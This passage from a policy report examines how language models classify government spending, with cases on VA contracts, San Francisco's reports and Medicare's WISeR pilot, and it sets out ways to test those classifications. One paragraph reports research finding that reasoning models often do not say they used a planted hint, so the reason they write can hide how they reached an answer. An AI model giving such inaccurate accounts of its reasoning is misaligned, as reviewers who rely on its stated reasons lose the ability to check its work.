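1. Does a law require the service?
2. Would stopping it for 90 days endanger care?
3. Can a named VA unit take it over?
4. Does another active contract duplicate it?

The model answers "yes," "no" or "not in the file." For a "yes" or a "no," it must copy out the passage that supports the answer. Each question also needs a codebook entry. The one for the second question might be:

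- **Definition:** within 90 days of the service stopping, a patient could realistically suffer an injury or miss treatment as a result.
- **Counts:** upkeep of equipment that moves, monitors or treats patients.
- **Doesn't count:** delays to training, reports or office work that no treatment depends on.
- **Tricky:** upkeep with no visit due in the 90 days. Answer "yes," because equipment can fail between visits.

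Ordinary code then turns the answers into a result. It keeps the contract if the answer to question 1 or 2 is "yes." It flags the contract only if both of those answers are "no" and the answer to question 3 or 4 is "yes," which means the VA can get the same service another way. If all four answers are "no," the contract goes to an official who can decide whether the service is worth having. In every other case, someone looks up the missing facts while the contract continues.

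The table shows how the questions apply to the two VA contracts, assuming that the internet contract gives an address and a connection speed but not what happens there.

| Question | Ceiling-lift upkeep | Internet service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Required by law? | Not in the file | Not in the file |
| 2. Would a 90-day stop endanger care? | Yes: "critical safety devices for employees and patients" | Not in the file |
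| 3. Can a named unit take it over? | Not in the file | Not in the file |
| 4. Duplicated? | Not in the file | Not in the file |
| Result | Keep | Look up the missing facts |

If the model had received only a garbled file for the ceiling lifts, it should have answered "not in the file" four times, and someone would have looked for the contract. For the internet service, the model has to name the unit and cite a passage, so it can no longer guess that VA staff could probably do the work.

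Other records could supply most of the missing information. Lawyers could list the services that statutes require, and each VA unit could list the work it has agreed to take on. A register of active contracts would help with question 4. With those records attached, the model could cite them and use them to support a "no" to the first question, which a contract alone rarely can.

If the records show that the internet line serves a hospital whose staff need it to read patients' charts, the answer to question 2 is "yes" and the VA keeps the line. If the line instead serves an office that decides disability claims, all four answers could be "no." Nobody would miss treatment, no VA unit can replace the supplier, and there is no second line. The law requires the VA to decide claims, but presumably no statute mentions this internet line. An official would then have to decide whether to keep it.

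That result shows that the wording is ambiguous. Someone has to decide whether "care" includes paying benefits, and whether question 1 protects only services that a law names or also whatever a legal duty depends on. Lavingia's prompt also left open whether "care" includes paying benefits, but here a contract with four "no" answers goes to an official.

Other choices are also debatable. Ninety days is long enough for most office work to look urgent to somebody, but too short to show the value of a cancer registry or a research project, so a "no" to question 2 isn't enough to flag a contract. A second internet line might be a wasteful duplicate or a deliberate backup, and the codebook would have to specify which. Protecting everything the law requires also protects services that are no longer useful, on the ground that only Congress should end them.

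The criterion does not include price, so a necessary service bought at three times the going rate would pass. An operator who wanted to detect extravagance would need price records and a separate test.

### San Francisco's search for required reports

San Francisco used a language model for a much narrower question. Its laws and resolutions run to about 16 million words, and many of them order city departments to write reports. Nobody had a full list of these orders, so the City Attorney's office worked with RegLab, a research group at Stanford University, to find them all.

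*Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes RegLab's Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). It first splits the legal code into separate provisions and attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references that bear on each. A language model then classifies the provisions and extracts details, and the tool organizes the results. Whether a provision orders a department to write a report depends mostly on the text, which the model reads. A wrong answer at this stage would waste a few minutes of a lawyer's time.

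STARA found 528 required reports, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The office set aside 40 that it couldn't readily amend because, for example, they were in the City Charter or tied to a voter-approved measure. It then asked departments which of the other 488 they no longer produced, could combine with something else, or no longer thought useful. The resulting ordinance proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34. It left the other 314, or 64 percent of the 488, unchanged.

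Some of the deletions were easy. The public works director had to report every two years on sidewalk zones for newspaper racks, and the city had removed the last racks by 2025. But "no longer useful" is a value judgment, and a department asked whether a report on its own conduct is still useful has some reason to want it deleted.

Those judgments caused problems when the ordinance reached the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, in June 2026. By then it was 362 pages long. Mission Local (2026) reported that the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, said she and a staff member had trouble working out what some parts changed. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Claude to understand the text. The board postponed its vote for two weeks.

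In that time, amendments restored several reports, including data on domestic violence and sexual harassment. The board passed the ordinance 7 to 4 on July 14. Mission Local reported that Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected to auditing the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Melgar agreed with the substance of the changes but voted no because of the process. She said that getting rid of reports involved "policy decisions."

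The search seems to have gone well, and elected officials made the final decisions in public. But the ordinance put the newspaper racks and the surveillance audits into a single vote, which was the weak point. The City Attorney's office could have sent the board one ordinance for reports about things that no longer exist and another for reports that somebody might still want. Supervisor Shamann Walton made a similar point when he said the ordinance should have been broken into smaller pieces.

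## Testing the classifications before anyone acts on them

A model can misapply even a careful criterion, so an operator should test its answers before cancelling anything. Five tests are worth running, listed roughly from least to most effort: repeating the run, rewording the prompt, trying a second model, comparing similar items, and having people who know the programs judge a sample. The last test is the only one that estimates how often the flags are right, since the others mostly show whether the answers are consistent.

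### Repeat runs

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Implementing Climate Budgeting in Buenos Aires* (Alblwai, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) describes how this hampered a Columbia University team that used Claude to find climate spending in the city's budget. The team had 45,444 budget lines from 2025 and wanted to know what share of the money served the city's climate goals. The share and the number of lines Claude tagged both changed when the team ran the same prompt in a new chat or when a different team member ran it.

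Repeat runs are an easy way to find the items a model labels inconsistently. If it flags a contract in three runs out of five, the file or the criterion is probably unclear or incomplete, and a person should review the contract. Turning a setting called temperature down to zero removes most of the variation and makes the list easier to reproduce, but it also hides the doubtful contracts, because they now get the same label every time.

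The Buenos Aires team solved the problem by removing nearly all the judgment and having Claude match keywords strictly in the final version. Spending counted in full if a climate keyword appeared in the program's name, and at 40 percent if one appeared only in a lower-level field. The team also replaced Claude's written reasons with fixed fields, because they found that writing a reason led it to reinterpret the rules. Under these rules, 6.46 percent of spending counted as climate spending. The team calls this a lower bound because the rules miss, on every run, any climate program whose budget lines lack a listed keyword.

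Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the criterion is right, or even that the model applies it correctly. Even if Fox had asked ChatGPT his 1,162 questions ten times and received identical answers, he and McDonald would still have meant different things by "DEI."

### Reworded prompts

Before settling on keywords, the Buenos Aires team tried eight setups on the same budget and the same keyword list. They varied whether Claude could go beyond keyword matches, whether it could consult the city's climate plan, and whether programs with a legal duty to consider climate got a separate weight. The climate share of the budget ranged from 7.85 to 14.92 percent, a difference of roughly a trillion pesos. Oddly, the highest figure came from a setup that told Claude not to use its own inference. The team concluded that writing out its reasons had led Claude to use inference anyway.

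Those changes affected the method as well as the wording. A cleaner test keeps the criterion fixed and changes only the wording. An operator could ask whether stopping a service for 90 days would endanger care, and then whether care could safely continue for 90 days without the service. A model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself. The insurance experiment described earlier suggests that such contradictions will be fairly common, at least with weaker models.

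Even small changes in the labels can alter what someone concludes from them. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might have, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones. For each, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as human labels.

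The larger models led to wrong conclusions on about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and the smallest on about half. They missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest, at close to 70 percent, when the difference measured with human labels was near the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Careful prompting offered little protection, since the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation that the researchers could explain, compared with 21 percent for the type of task.

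The paper defines "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion through the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. Doing it on purpose was easy. When the human labels showed no difference between two groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference for 94.4 percent of hypotheses. Where a real difference existed, some combination could hide it in 98.1 percent of cases and reverse it in 68.3 percent. An official who wanted to claim that contracts signed under the last administration are more often wasteful could probably get that result by trying a few models and wordings and reporting only one. Nobody looking at the final prompt could tell that this had happened.

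The study tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Stronger models did better, so current ones presumably make fewer such errors. But Baumann and colleagues dropped any text on which the human labelers disagreed, so their tasks were less ambiguous than a review of "waste" would be. They recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. An agency could do both with very little effort.

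### A second model

Private foundations in the United States report each grant they make on a tax form, with a short statement of its purpose. These statements look much like the entries in a public grants database. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) set out to measure how much of this grant money reached universities for research. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini) used the same written codebook to label 121,070 distinct statements, covering about 800,000 grants, as "research," "not research" or "unclear."

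The three models disagreed on 20 percent of the texts, which accounted for 11 percent of the dollars. An operator can use these disagreements to separate the texts that need human review from those that may not. Agreement is limited evidence that a classification is right, because the models' mistakes are related. Three people also read a sample of 651 texts, and on 25 of them (3.8 percent) all three models differed from the people's final answer about whether the grant was for research. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.2 percent.

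Some of these shared errors may be the human readers' mistakes rather than the models'. When Koomullil compared the models with one reader's labels alone, all three models differed from that reader on 59 texts. On 47 of those, at least one of the other two readers had given the models' answer. Still, the models erred together far more often than chance would predict, whichever human reading was used as the reference.

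One description, just the word "Education," appeared on 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. If a model had misread it, the total would have changed by more than the value of all the research grants combined. Agencies reuse standard descriptions, so it makes sense for a person to check the ones that cover the most money, even when the models agree on them.

### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the operator gives the model two items that differ in one respect. If the difference doesn't matter under the criterion, the labels should be the same. For example, the operator could add "in support of direct patient care" to the first sentence of an office furniture contract without changing the work. Swapping the ethnic group named in a grant description would test for what went wrong with the two veterans' programs at the NEH. Pairs of real items also work. GAO found the inconsistent PART answers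 by comparing programs of the same kind.

Some pairs of budget lines look alike but should get different labels. The Buenos Aires keyword list included *aislamiento*, which means thermal insulation in a building program and quarantine in a health program. Notes in the list limited the word to construction and energy, but the team's first prompt left those notes out, and Claude tagged health and social services as climate spending. Testing a line for school insulation alongside one for a quarantine ward would have exposed the mistake. Fixing how the prompt handled such words helped cut the lines awaiting human review from 7,411 to 327.

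An operator needs both sorts of pair. A model that flagged every contract would pass all the tests in which the labels should match.

### A sample judged by people who know the programs

To find out how often the model is right, people have to read some of the same files and apply the same codebook. They need to know the programs, because someone who has never worked in a hospital may not know what a lift contract is for. They should also work without seeing the model's labels or each other's. Otherwise, their agreement with the model proves little.

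*Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of political pressure on the US central bank, checked language models' classifications against human judgments. Three models sorted news articles into two kinds of pressure on interest rates, or marked them as irrelevant. Human raters then judged 250 of the articles using the same instructions and definitions, without discussing them. A random sample would have contained too few of the rarer kinds, so the researchers drew 100 articles from the models' largest category and 75 from each of the others. A spending review needs to sample this way too, because if 2 percent of contracts should be cut, a random sample of 200 would include only about four of them.

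Suppose two raters each judge 200 contracts, with these results:

| | Second rater flags | Second rater keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| First rater keeps | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agree on 160 contracts, or 80 percent. But two people who each flagged a quarter of the contracts at random would also agree fairly often. Both would flag a contract 0.25 × 0.25 of the time and both would keep it 0.75 × 0.75 of the time, which comes to 62.5 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

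kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47.

So the two raters' agreement was a little under halfway from chance to perfect. They flagged 70 contracts between them but agreed on only 30.

Percentage agreement overstates reliability even more when flags are rare. If two raters each flagged four of 200 contracts and had two flags in common, they would agree 98 percent of the time, but kappa would be only 0.49.

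Koomullil's study gives an idea of how consistently people classify grants. Any two of its three readers agreed on whether a grant was for research in 82 to 87 percent of the texts, with a kappa between 0.51 and 0.64. All three agreed in 77 percent. One reader went through 150 of the texts again some weeks later and chose the same one of the three labels only 75 percent of the time.

The three models matched the people's final answer on research for 86 to 89 percent of the sampled texts, or about 97 percent when weighted by dollars. The individual readers matched it for 85 to 93 percent of texts, but they had an advantage because the final answer was built from their labels. So on a question with a written codebook, models that were not the strongest of late 2026 came about as close to the final answer as a person would.

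### What is known about models sorting budgets

There is less evidence on public spending. The Buenos Aires figure has no accuracy rate because the team had not yet compared Claude's tags with a person's. Alblwai and colleagues recommend that the city next have a reviewer independently tag about 100 lines. According to *AI is Enhancing Fiscal Transparency in Brazil* (2024), Brazil's Treasury uses AI to sort about 100,000 state and local budget records a year by function, such as health or education. A published international standard defines those functions, so officials can check disputed labels against it.

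*AI for Climate Finance* (2025) tested whether a system could find spending on early-warning systems for disasters in development banks' project documents, sort it into five types and assign amounts to each. The best version was 87 percent accurate. Of the labels it assigned, 89 percent were right, and it found 83 percent of what it should have found. Training or testing a model on officials' own labels is harder because the officials may have been inconsistent. Development Initiatives, a nonprofit that analyzes aid data, pointed out before the 2023 UN climate conference that a model will do badly at predicting a donor's climate labels if the donor assigned them haphazardly. Likewise, if a model does badly at predicting which spending an agency cancelled in the past, it could be because the agency followed no consistent rule.

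This work shows that models can sort budget items into fairly well-defined categories with accuracy that is good by human standards. None of it tested models on whether spending was wasteful. An operator can hope for similar results on a question like "Is this equipment maintenance?" but has no comparable evidence for "Is this worth the money?"

### Why a rare target makes a poor list

An accurate model can still produce a list of contracts to cancel that is mostly wrong. In a hypothetical agency with 76,000 contracts, 2 percent should be cancelled, and the model flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 1,368 contracts correctly and 3,724 wrongly, so about 73 percent of the contracts on its list should be kept.

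| | Should go | Should stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,368 | 3,724 | 5,092 |
| Not flagged | 152 | 70,756 | 70,908 |
| Total | 1,520 | 74,480 | 76,000 |

Only 1,368 of the 5,092 flags (about 27 percent) are correct. The model wrongly flags only a small share of the contracts that should stay, but there are so many of those contracts that wrong flags outnumber correct ones by nearly three to one.

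Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The model in the table is right about 95 percent of the time, but a model that flagged nothing would be right 98 percent of the time. The same thing happened in a real test in *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), where a language model sorted articles by the economic policy they discussed. On fiscal policy and government spending, it was 91.3 percent accurate, but its F1 score was only 59.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of targets found, so it doesn't count the many easy cases a model correctly leaves unflagged. With a cutoff chosen by a different rule, the same model's accuracy fell to 79.0 percent and its F1 to 52.2.

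Keeping only the contracts that two models flag would make the list more accurate, but by less than if the models' mistakes were unrelated. In Koomullil's sample, the errors of any two models had a correlation of about 0.4, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the second model in this example had the same error rates as the first and their errors had that correlation, they would share about 1,600 wrong flags and 1,290 right ones. About 45 percent of the shared flags would then be right, up from 27 percent with one model. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would be about 87 percent.

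Checking a random sample of flagged contracts can quickly give an estimate of how many flags are correct. If experts check 100 flags at random and find 27 correct, the share for the whole list is probably between 18 and 36 percent. Missed contracts are much harder to find. In the table, only about one in 470 unflagged contracts should have been flagged, so reading a hundred of them would usually turn up none. Sampling the unflagged contracts on which repeat runs or a second model disagreed is more productive.

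### How sure to be before cancelling

Whether 27 percent is good enough depends on what happens to the list. The earlier rule for flagging also works for cancelling. If C is the cost of a wrong cancellation and B the benefit of a right one, an agency should cancel only when p, the probability that the contract really should go, is high enough:

p > C / (B + C).

If a wrong cancellation does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, then C = 9B and the threshold is 9B / 10B, or 90 percent. The nine-to-one ratio is also an assumption, but it is plausible for a hospital that would have to find a new supplier while its equipment went unserviced.

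If an agency cancelled every contract on the list that was 27 percent correct, then for every 100 contracts it would gain 27B from the right cancellations and lose 73 × 9B, or 657B, from the wrong ones. For 90 percent of its flags to be correct while still catching the same 1,368 contracts, the model could make only 152 wrong flags. Its error rate on contracts that should stay would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

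The threshold also varies by type of contract. An agency that cancels a magazine subscription by mistake can renew it the next day, so C may be no larger than B, which would put the threshold at 50 percent or less. Subscriptions and ceiling lifts therefore need different cutoffs. The operator can sort the flags by type, have experts check some of each, and use the share they find right as the estimate of p for that type. The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute because it did badly at separating right answers from wrong ones in Wu and Xiao's test of redefined words.

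### When the experts disagree

All of these calculations assume that the right answer is known. For 152 of the 651 texts in Koomullil's study, the three readers disagreed about whether the grant was for research. They then met, reread those texts with all the first labels in view, and unanimously classified 107 as research, 17 as not research and 28 as unclear.

On 53 of the 152 texts, the group's answer about research differed from the one most readers had given separately, so a majority vote would have given a different result. Usually the group moved toward "research," sometimes because the others came to agree with the one reader who had chosen it at first. Discussion evidently brought out considerations that voting would have ignored, although it might also have let a persuasive reader win. The readers didn't record their reasons, so nobody can tell which happened. In a spending review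 the reasons are worth recording, because each one can become an entry in the codebook. The operator should then test the revised codebook on contracts the experts haven't seen, since they already know the answers to the old ones.

The choice of expert can matter more than the size of the sample. The estimated research total varied by $3.93 billion depending on which of the three readers supplied the labels, 2.7 times the range of uncertainty from reading only a sample. The estimate was $11.29 billion with the first reader's labels alone and $13.49 billion with the group's answers. An agency that had one official check the model would report a single estimate, with no sign that a colleague's labels would have produced a different one.

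Sometimes more than one answer is reasonable, and making the experts pick one hides that. The usual way to choose a model is to collect one rating per item from each person, combine the ratings into a single "correct" answer, and pick the model that matches it most often. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) studied how forcing a single choice affects this method in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. People and models may consider the same two ratings acceptable but choose different ones when they have to pick.

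A model can agree with experts more often than another model and still make more real mistakes. In an invented example, experts label 100 contracts. Sixty have a clear answer, and on the other 40 the experts think either label is defensible but must choose one. Model A gets 54 of the clear contracts right and happens to match the experts' choice on 36 of the others, for a score of 90. Model B gets 59 of the clear contracts right but matches on only 22 of the others, for a score of 81. The operator picks Model A because of its higher score, even though it made six real mistakes and Model B made one.

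Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Models selected by the usual method performed as much as 31 percent worse than those selected using these fuller answers. The tasks involved rating the output of other AI systems, so the loss in a spending review could be smaller or larger. But the change adds very little work, since the experts are already reading the contracts and would only need the option to tick two boxes.

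Some contracts will have two ticks because they lack a fact that somebody can look up, and others because a codebook entry is unclear. The rest involve disputes about the standard, like the one over the county bus, and more testing won't settle them. The operator should take these disputed contracts off the cancellation list and send them, with both answers, to the official who can choose the standard.

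## Reviewing flagged items and answering for the decision

In 2025, both agencies could point to a person who was able to check the model's answers before anything was cancelled. The VA described several levels of review, and Fox could read ChatGPT's answers before he used them. Whether such a person corrects the model's errors depends a good deal on what the agency gives them to work with.

### What a reviewer needs

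A reviewer needs the whole file. Someone who reads only the model's summary of the ceiling-lift contract would learn that it was probably for "administrative or related support services" and would have no reason to suspect that it kept patients from falling. The reviewer also needs the written criterion, because without it they will judge the contract by their own idea of waste.

Agencies often don't work out in advance how long a review will take, though this is easy to do. Reviewers had 11 hours to check the VA's February 2025 list of 1,049 contract actions. At half an hour per action, that would have taken 48 people working without a break.

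The reviewer must also be able to remove a flag without asking the people who wanted the cut. At the NEH, McDonald could object to cancellations but in practice couldn't stop them. Tired reviewers will also approve more cancellations if approving one takes a click and stopping one takes a written defense.

Finally, the list should include some items that the model didn't flag. A reviewer who sees only flagged contracts can remove false positives but will never find a false negative. A mixed list, with the model's labels hidden, also lets the operator test the review. Suppose the operator adds 20 contracts that experts have decided to keep, and the reviewers vote to cancel eight of them. The review is then missing roughly 40 percent of such false positives, and nobody should rely on it yet.

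### Experiments on people checking AI

Training alone doesn't make people good at catching a model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and a language model's advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group got sound advice on every case, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9 percent on diagnosis and the second 73.3 percent, although nobody had to follow the advice. Both groups had a model's help, so the study compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice.

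The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labeling task. Some participants had to correct any error they reported, so reporting an error took more work. They engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The VA's 255-character justifications put a similar burden on anyone who wanted to save a contract. The study also found that people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

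Review can also work well. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening divided more than 105,000 women into two groups. In one, AI software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores. In the other, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 in the other group, with 44 percent less reading. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5 percent with the software and 1.4 percent without it.

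That software was an image classifier, not a language model, and the setting was unusually favorable. The radiologists were specialists who looked at the original scan and made the decision themselves. A biopsy could later show whether they were right. A spending review can copy most of these conditions, but it has no comparable test to confirm that an expense was not worth the money.

### What a usable reason contains

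Reviewers tend to rely on the model's rationale because it is short and usually well written. But a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, and its stated reason may have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent, even though both wrote out their reasoning at length. Newer models may do better, but a model that flagged a contract because the prompt told it to be aggressive could still easily write a rationale about the contract's distance from patient care.

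An operator can get around this problem by asking for a reason that the reviewer can check without trusting the model. Besides the quoted passage that the four-question criterion requires, the reason should include the question being answered, any relevant information missing from the file, and the fact that would reverse the result. An invented example for a lift contract might read: "Question 3: Can a named unit take over the work? Yes. The engineering unit's list of agreed work includes 'lift inspection' (page 2). The file doesn't show whether the unit has spare staff. If it doesn't, the answer is no."

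A reviewer can confirm the quotation in a minute and call the engineering unit. If both checks succeed, the evidence supports the answer regardless of how the model produced it. But a reason like "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" contains nothing the reviewer can look up.

### Medicare's review of "wasteful" services

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Here "model" means a payment experiment, not an AI system. Doctors in those states need approval before certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, if they want assurance that Medicare will pay. If they don't request approval,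 a company reviews the claim before payment.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) defines waste as spending that Medicare could cut "without adversely affecting quality of care or health outcomes." Reviewers apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, which set out when it pays for a given service, rather than this definition, which is nearly as open as the ones discussed earlier. CMS chose services that already had published rules and tried to leave out any for which a delay would be dangerous. So although "wasteful" is a contested word, WISeR reviewers have a written criterion to apply, which the VA and NEH reviews lacked.

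The rules for refusing a request are also fairly careful. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with another clinician. If they perform the procedure anyway and Medicare denies the claim, they or the patient can appeal.

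CMS invited companies to use "enhanced technologies," a broad category that includes AI and machine learning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the program's records, notes that little is known about the systems the companies use. The public record therefore doesn't establish that WISeR depends on language models.

### How CMS pays the companies

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, as much as 20 percent according to EFF. To estimate the amount prevented, CMS counts the requests that never led to a paid claim and multiplies that number by the average payment for the service in the region. It then subtracts a percentage for the claims Medicare would have denied anyway.

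Suppose a company refuses 100 procedures that average $5,000 each, and Medicare used to deny 3 percent of such claims. The savings come to $500,000 × 0.97 = $485,000. A 20 percent share earns the company $97,000, and each further refusal that stands earns it another $970.

CMS argues that other terms cancel out the incentive to refuse too much. A company is paid only once however many times it refuses the same request, handles every resubmission at its own expense, and loses the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, lowers the pay of companies that score poorly on quality, and can remove them from the program.

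These terms work best when somebody contests the refusal. If a doctor gives up, the company keeps its payment even if the refusal was wrong, unless an audit catches the mistake. The quality penalty also looks small, since low scores reduce payment by 5 to 10 percent in the records EFF obtained. In the example, a 10 percent cut would cost the company $9,700, which it could recover with 12 more refusals.

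### WISeR's results so far

CMS had reasonable grounds for trying this. It reports that earlier approval requirements for five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, helped cut Medicare's spending on them over four years, from $51 million to $35 million per half-year. An evaluation of a similar requirement for repeated ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Unnecessary procedures can also hurt patients.

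WISeR has reduced use of the procedures it covers. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett that used health records from the program's first six months. Steroid injections for back pain fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and the other covered services fell by about 20 percent. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which makes it likelier that the approval requirement caused the drop. The effect faded between the first quarter and the second.

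Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether the procedures patients went without were wasteful. A program that refused requests at random would also reduce the number of procedures.

PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved on first submission and 84 percent after review. If those figures cover the same requests, reviewers reversed more than half of the initial refusals (22 of every 38), each of which a clinician was supposed to have checked. Some doctors may have added missing paperwork the second time. Even so, requiring a human to check every refusal evidently didn't make the first answer final, and much of the correction came through resubmission.

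The launch also went badly. One request waited 83 days for an answer that CMS wanted within three, and two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions." Doctors can resubmit a refused request, but they can't work out from a blank letter what to fix.

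Two other companies that wrote back to CMS, Genzeon and Zyter, mostly blamed a rushed start and reported that they had fixed the main problems. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients once had within about two weeks. Doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" in Tahir (2026), *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The letters and complaints are good evidence of delay, but they don't show how often companies refused care that met the coverage rules. CMS's audits could show that if the agency publishes them.

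The pilot may save only a modest amount in its first year, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health-policy research group KFF, carried by InsuranceNewsNet. Most of the spending on services the pilot covers, and most of the growth in that spending, was for skin substitutes used on wounds. Rising prices drove much of that growth, and an approval requirement doesn't directly affect prices.

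WISeR compares with the VA review as follows:

| | VA contract review, 2025 | WISeR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Distance from "direct patient care," with layers undefined | Published coverage rules for each service |
| Reviewer | VA staff, often under severe deadlines | A clinician for every refusal |
| Way to object | Staff justifications of up to 255 characters | Resubmission, discussion with a clinician, appeal of denied claims |
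| Incentive | A 10 percent target for cuts | A share of the spending prevented |

WISeR is better designed on the first three points. On the last, both reward finding waste, whether or not it is there.

### The housing department's tool

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sends about $77 billion a year to grantees. Irving Dennis, its acting chief financial officer, told senators in July 2026 that HUD doesn't know how they spend the money. He wants AI to collect information on every check a grantee writes to a supplier, along with the supporting invoice or contract, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). The stated aim is to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse.

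Dennis has a good case for collecting the records, because checks and invoices can show whether a grantee paid the same invoice twice, which a grant agreement can't. A tool that matches them would supply facts the VA script lacked. Dennis called a pilot with ten grantees a "great success" and planned to launch on September 30. He also said grantees could choose how often to submit data, so that the system wouldn't burden them.

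Judging whether an invoice is wasteful requires a criterion, whereas a mismatch is a matter of fact. If a shelter pays $900 for a staff training day, its paperwork may be perfect, but the tool can't determine whether the day was worthwhile until HUD decides what the grant is for. Housing and technology experts told FedScoop that the tool could lead to politically motivated decisions and that they worried small grantees couldn't afford to contest its errors. A shelter with four employees may not have accountants to answer a query, as a city housing agency does. A week before the planned launch, none of the dozens of housing organizations and think tanks FedScoop contacted had heard of the tool.

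At the hearing Dennis called the technology only "AI," so it is unclear whether a language model reads the invoices. HUD worked with a software company on the system. It has also awarded the data company Palantir a $500,000 contract connected with its Unified Grants System, but it is unclear how that contract relates to this tool. It is also unclear how HUD pays the tool's vendor. A vendor paid a set fee would gain nothing from extra flags, unlike the companies in WISeR.

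HUD will also need people to review the payments the tool flags. GAO found that the department's staff shrank by 29 percent in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (2026). If the tool checks a million payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, staff will have 10,000 false alarms to clear.

### Checking whether a cancellation saved money

An agency can check whether a cancellation saved money. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) checked the savings DOGE listed on its web page, about $110 billion for contracts, grants and leases. GAO didn't examine the accuracy of AI flags, so its figures don't show how many cancellations were mistakes.

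| | Number listed | Claimed savings | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13,440 | $61.0 billion | 43 percent of the savings came from contracts that agencies had fully or partly terminated |
| Grants | 15,887 | $49.2 billion | Too little information to verify the method behind 96 percent of the savings |
| Leases | 264 | $113 million | $31.8 million in savings, before moving costs and exit fees |

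GAO's examples suggest five checks, starting with whether the contract ended. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. After Defense officials explained the work, DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone, but the claim stayed on the page.

The next check is whether the cut freed any money. A contract has a ceiling, which is the most the government could spend under it, and a smaller sum that the agency has committed. DOGE said it calculated savings by subtracting the committed sum from the ceiling, which counts money the agency might never have spent. The Air Force lowered the ceiling of one $12.5 billion technology contract by $3.75 billion, and DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings. An official told GAO that the Air Force could raise the ceiling again if it needed to. For the 21 contracts GAO examined closely, DOGE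 claimed $7.5 billion in savings, while agencies had released $77.8 million in committed funds, about 1 percent of the claim. GAO didn't choose the sample to represent the whole list, and lower ceilings may still prevent some future spending.

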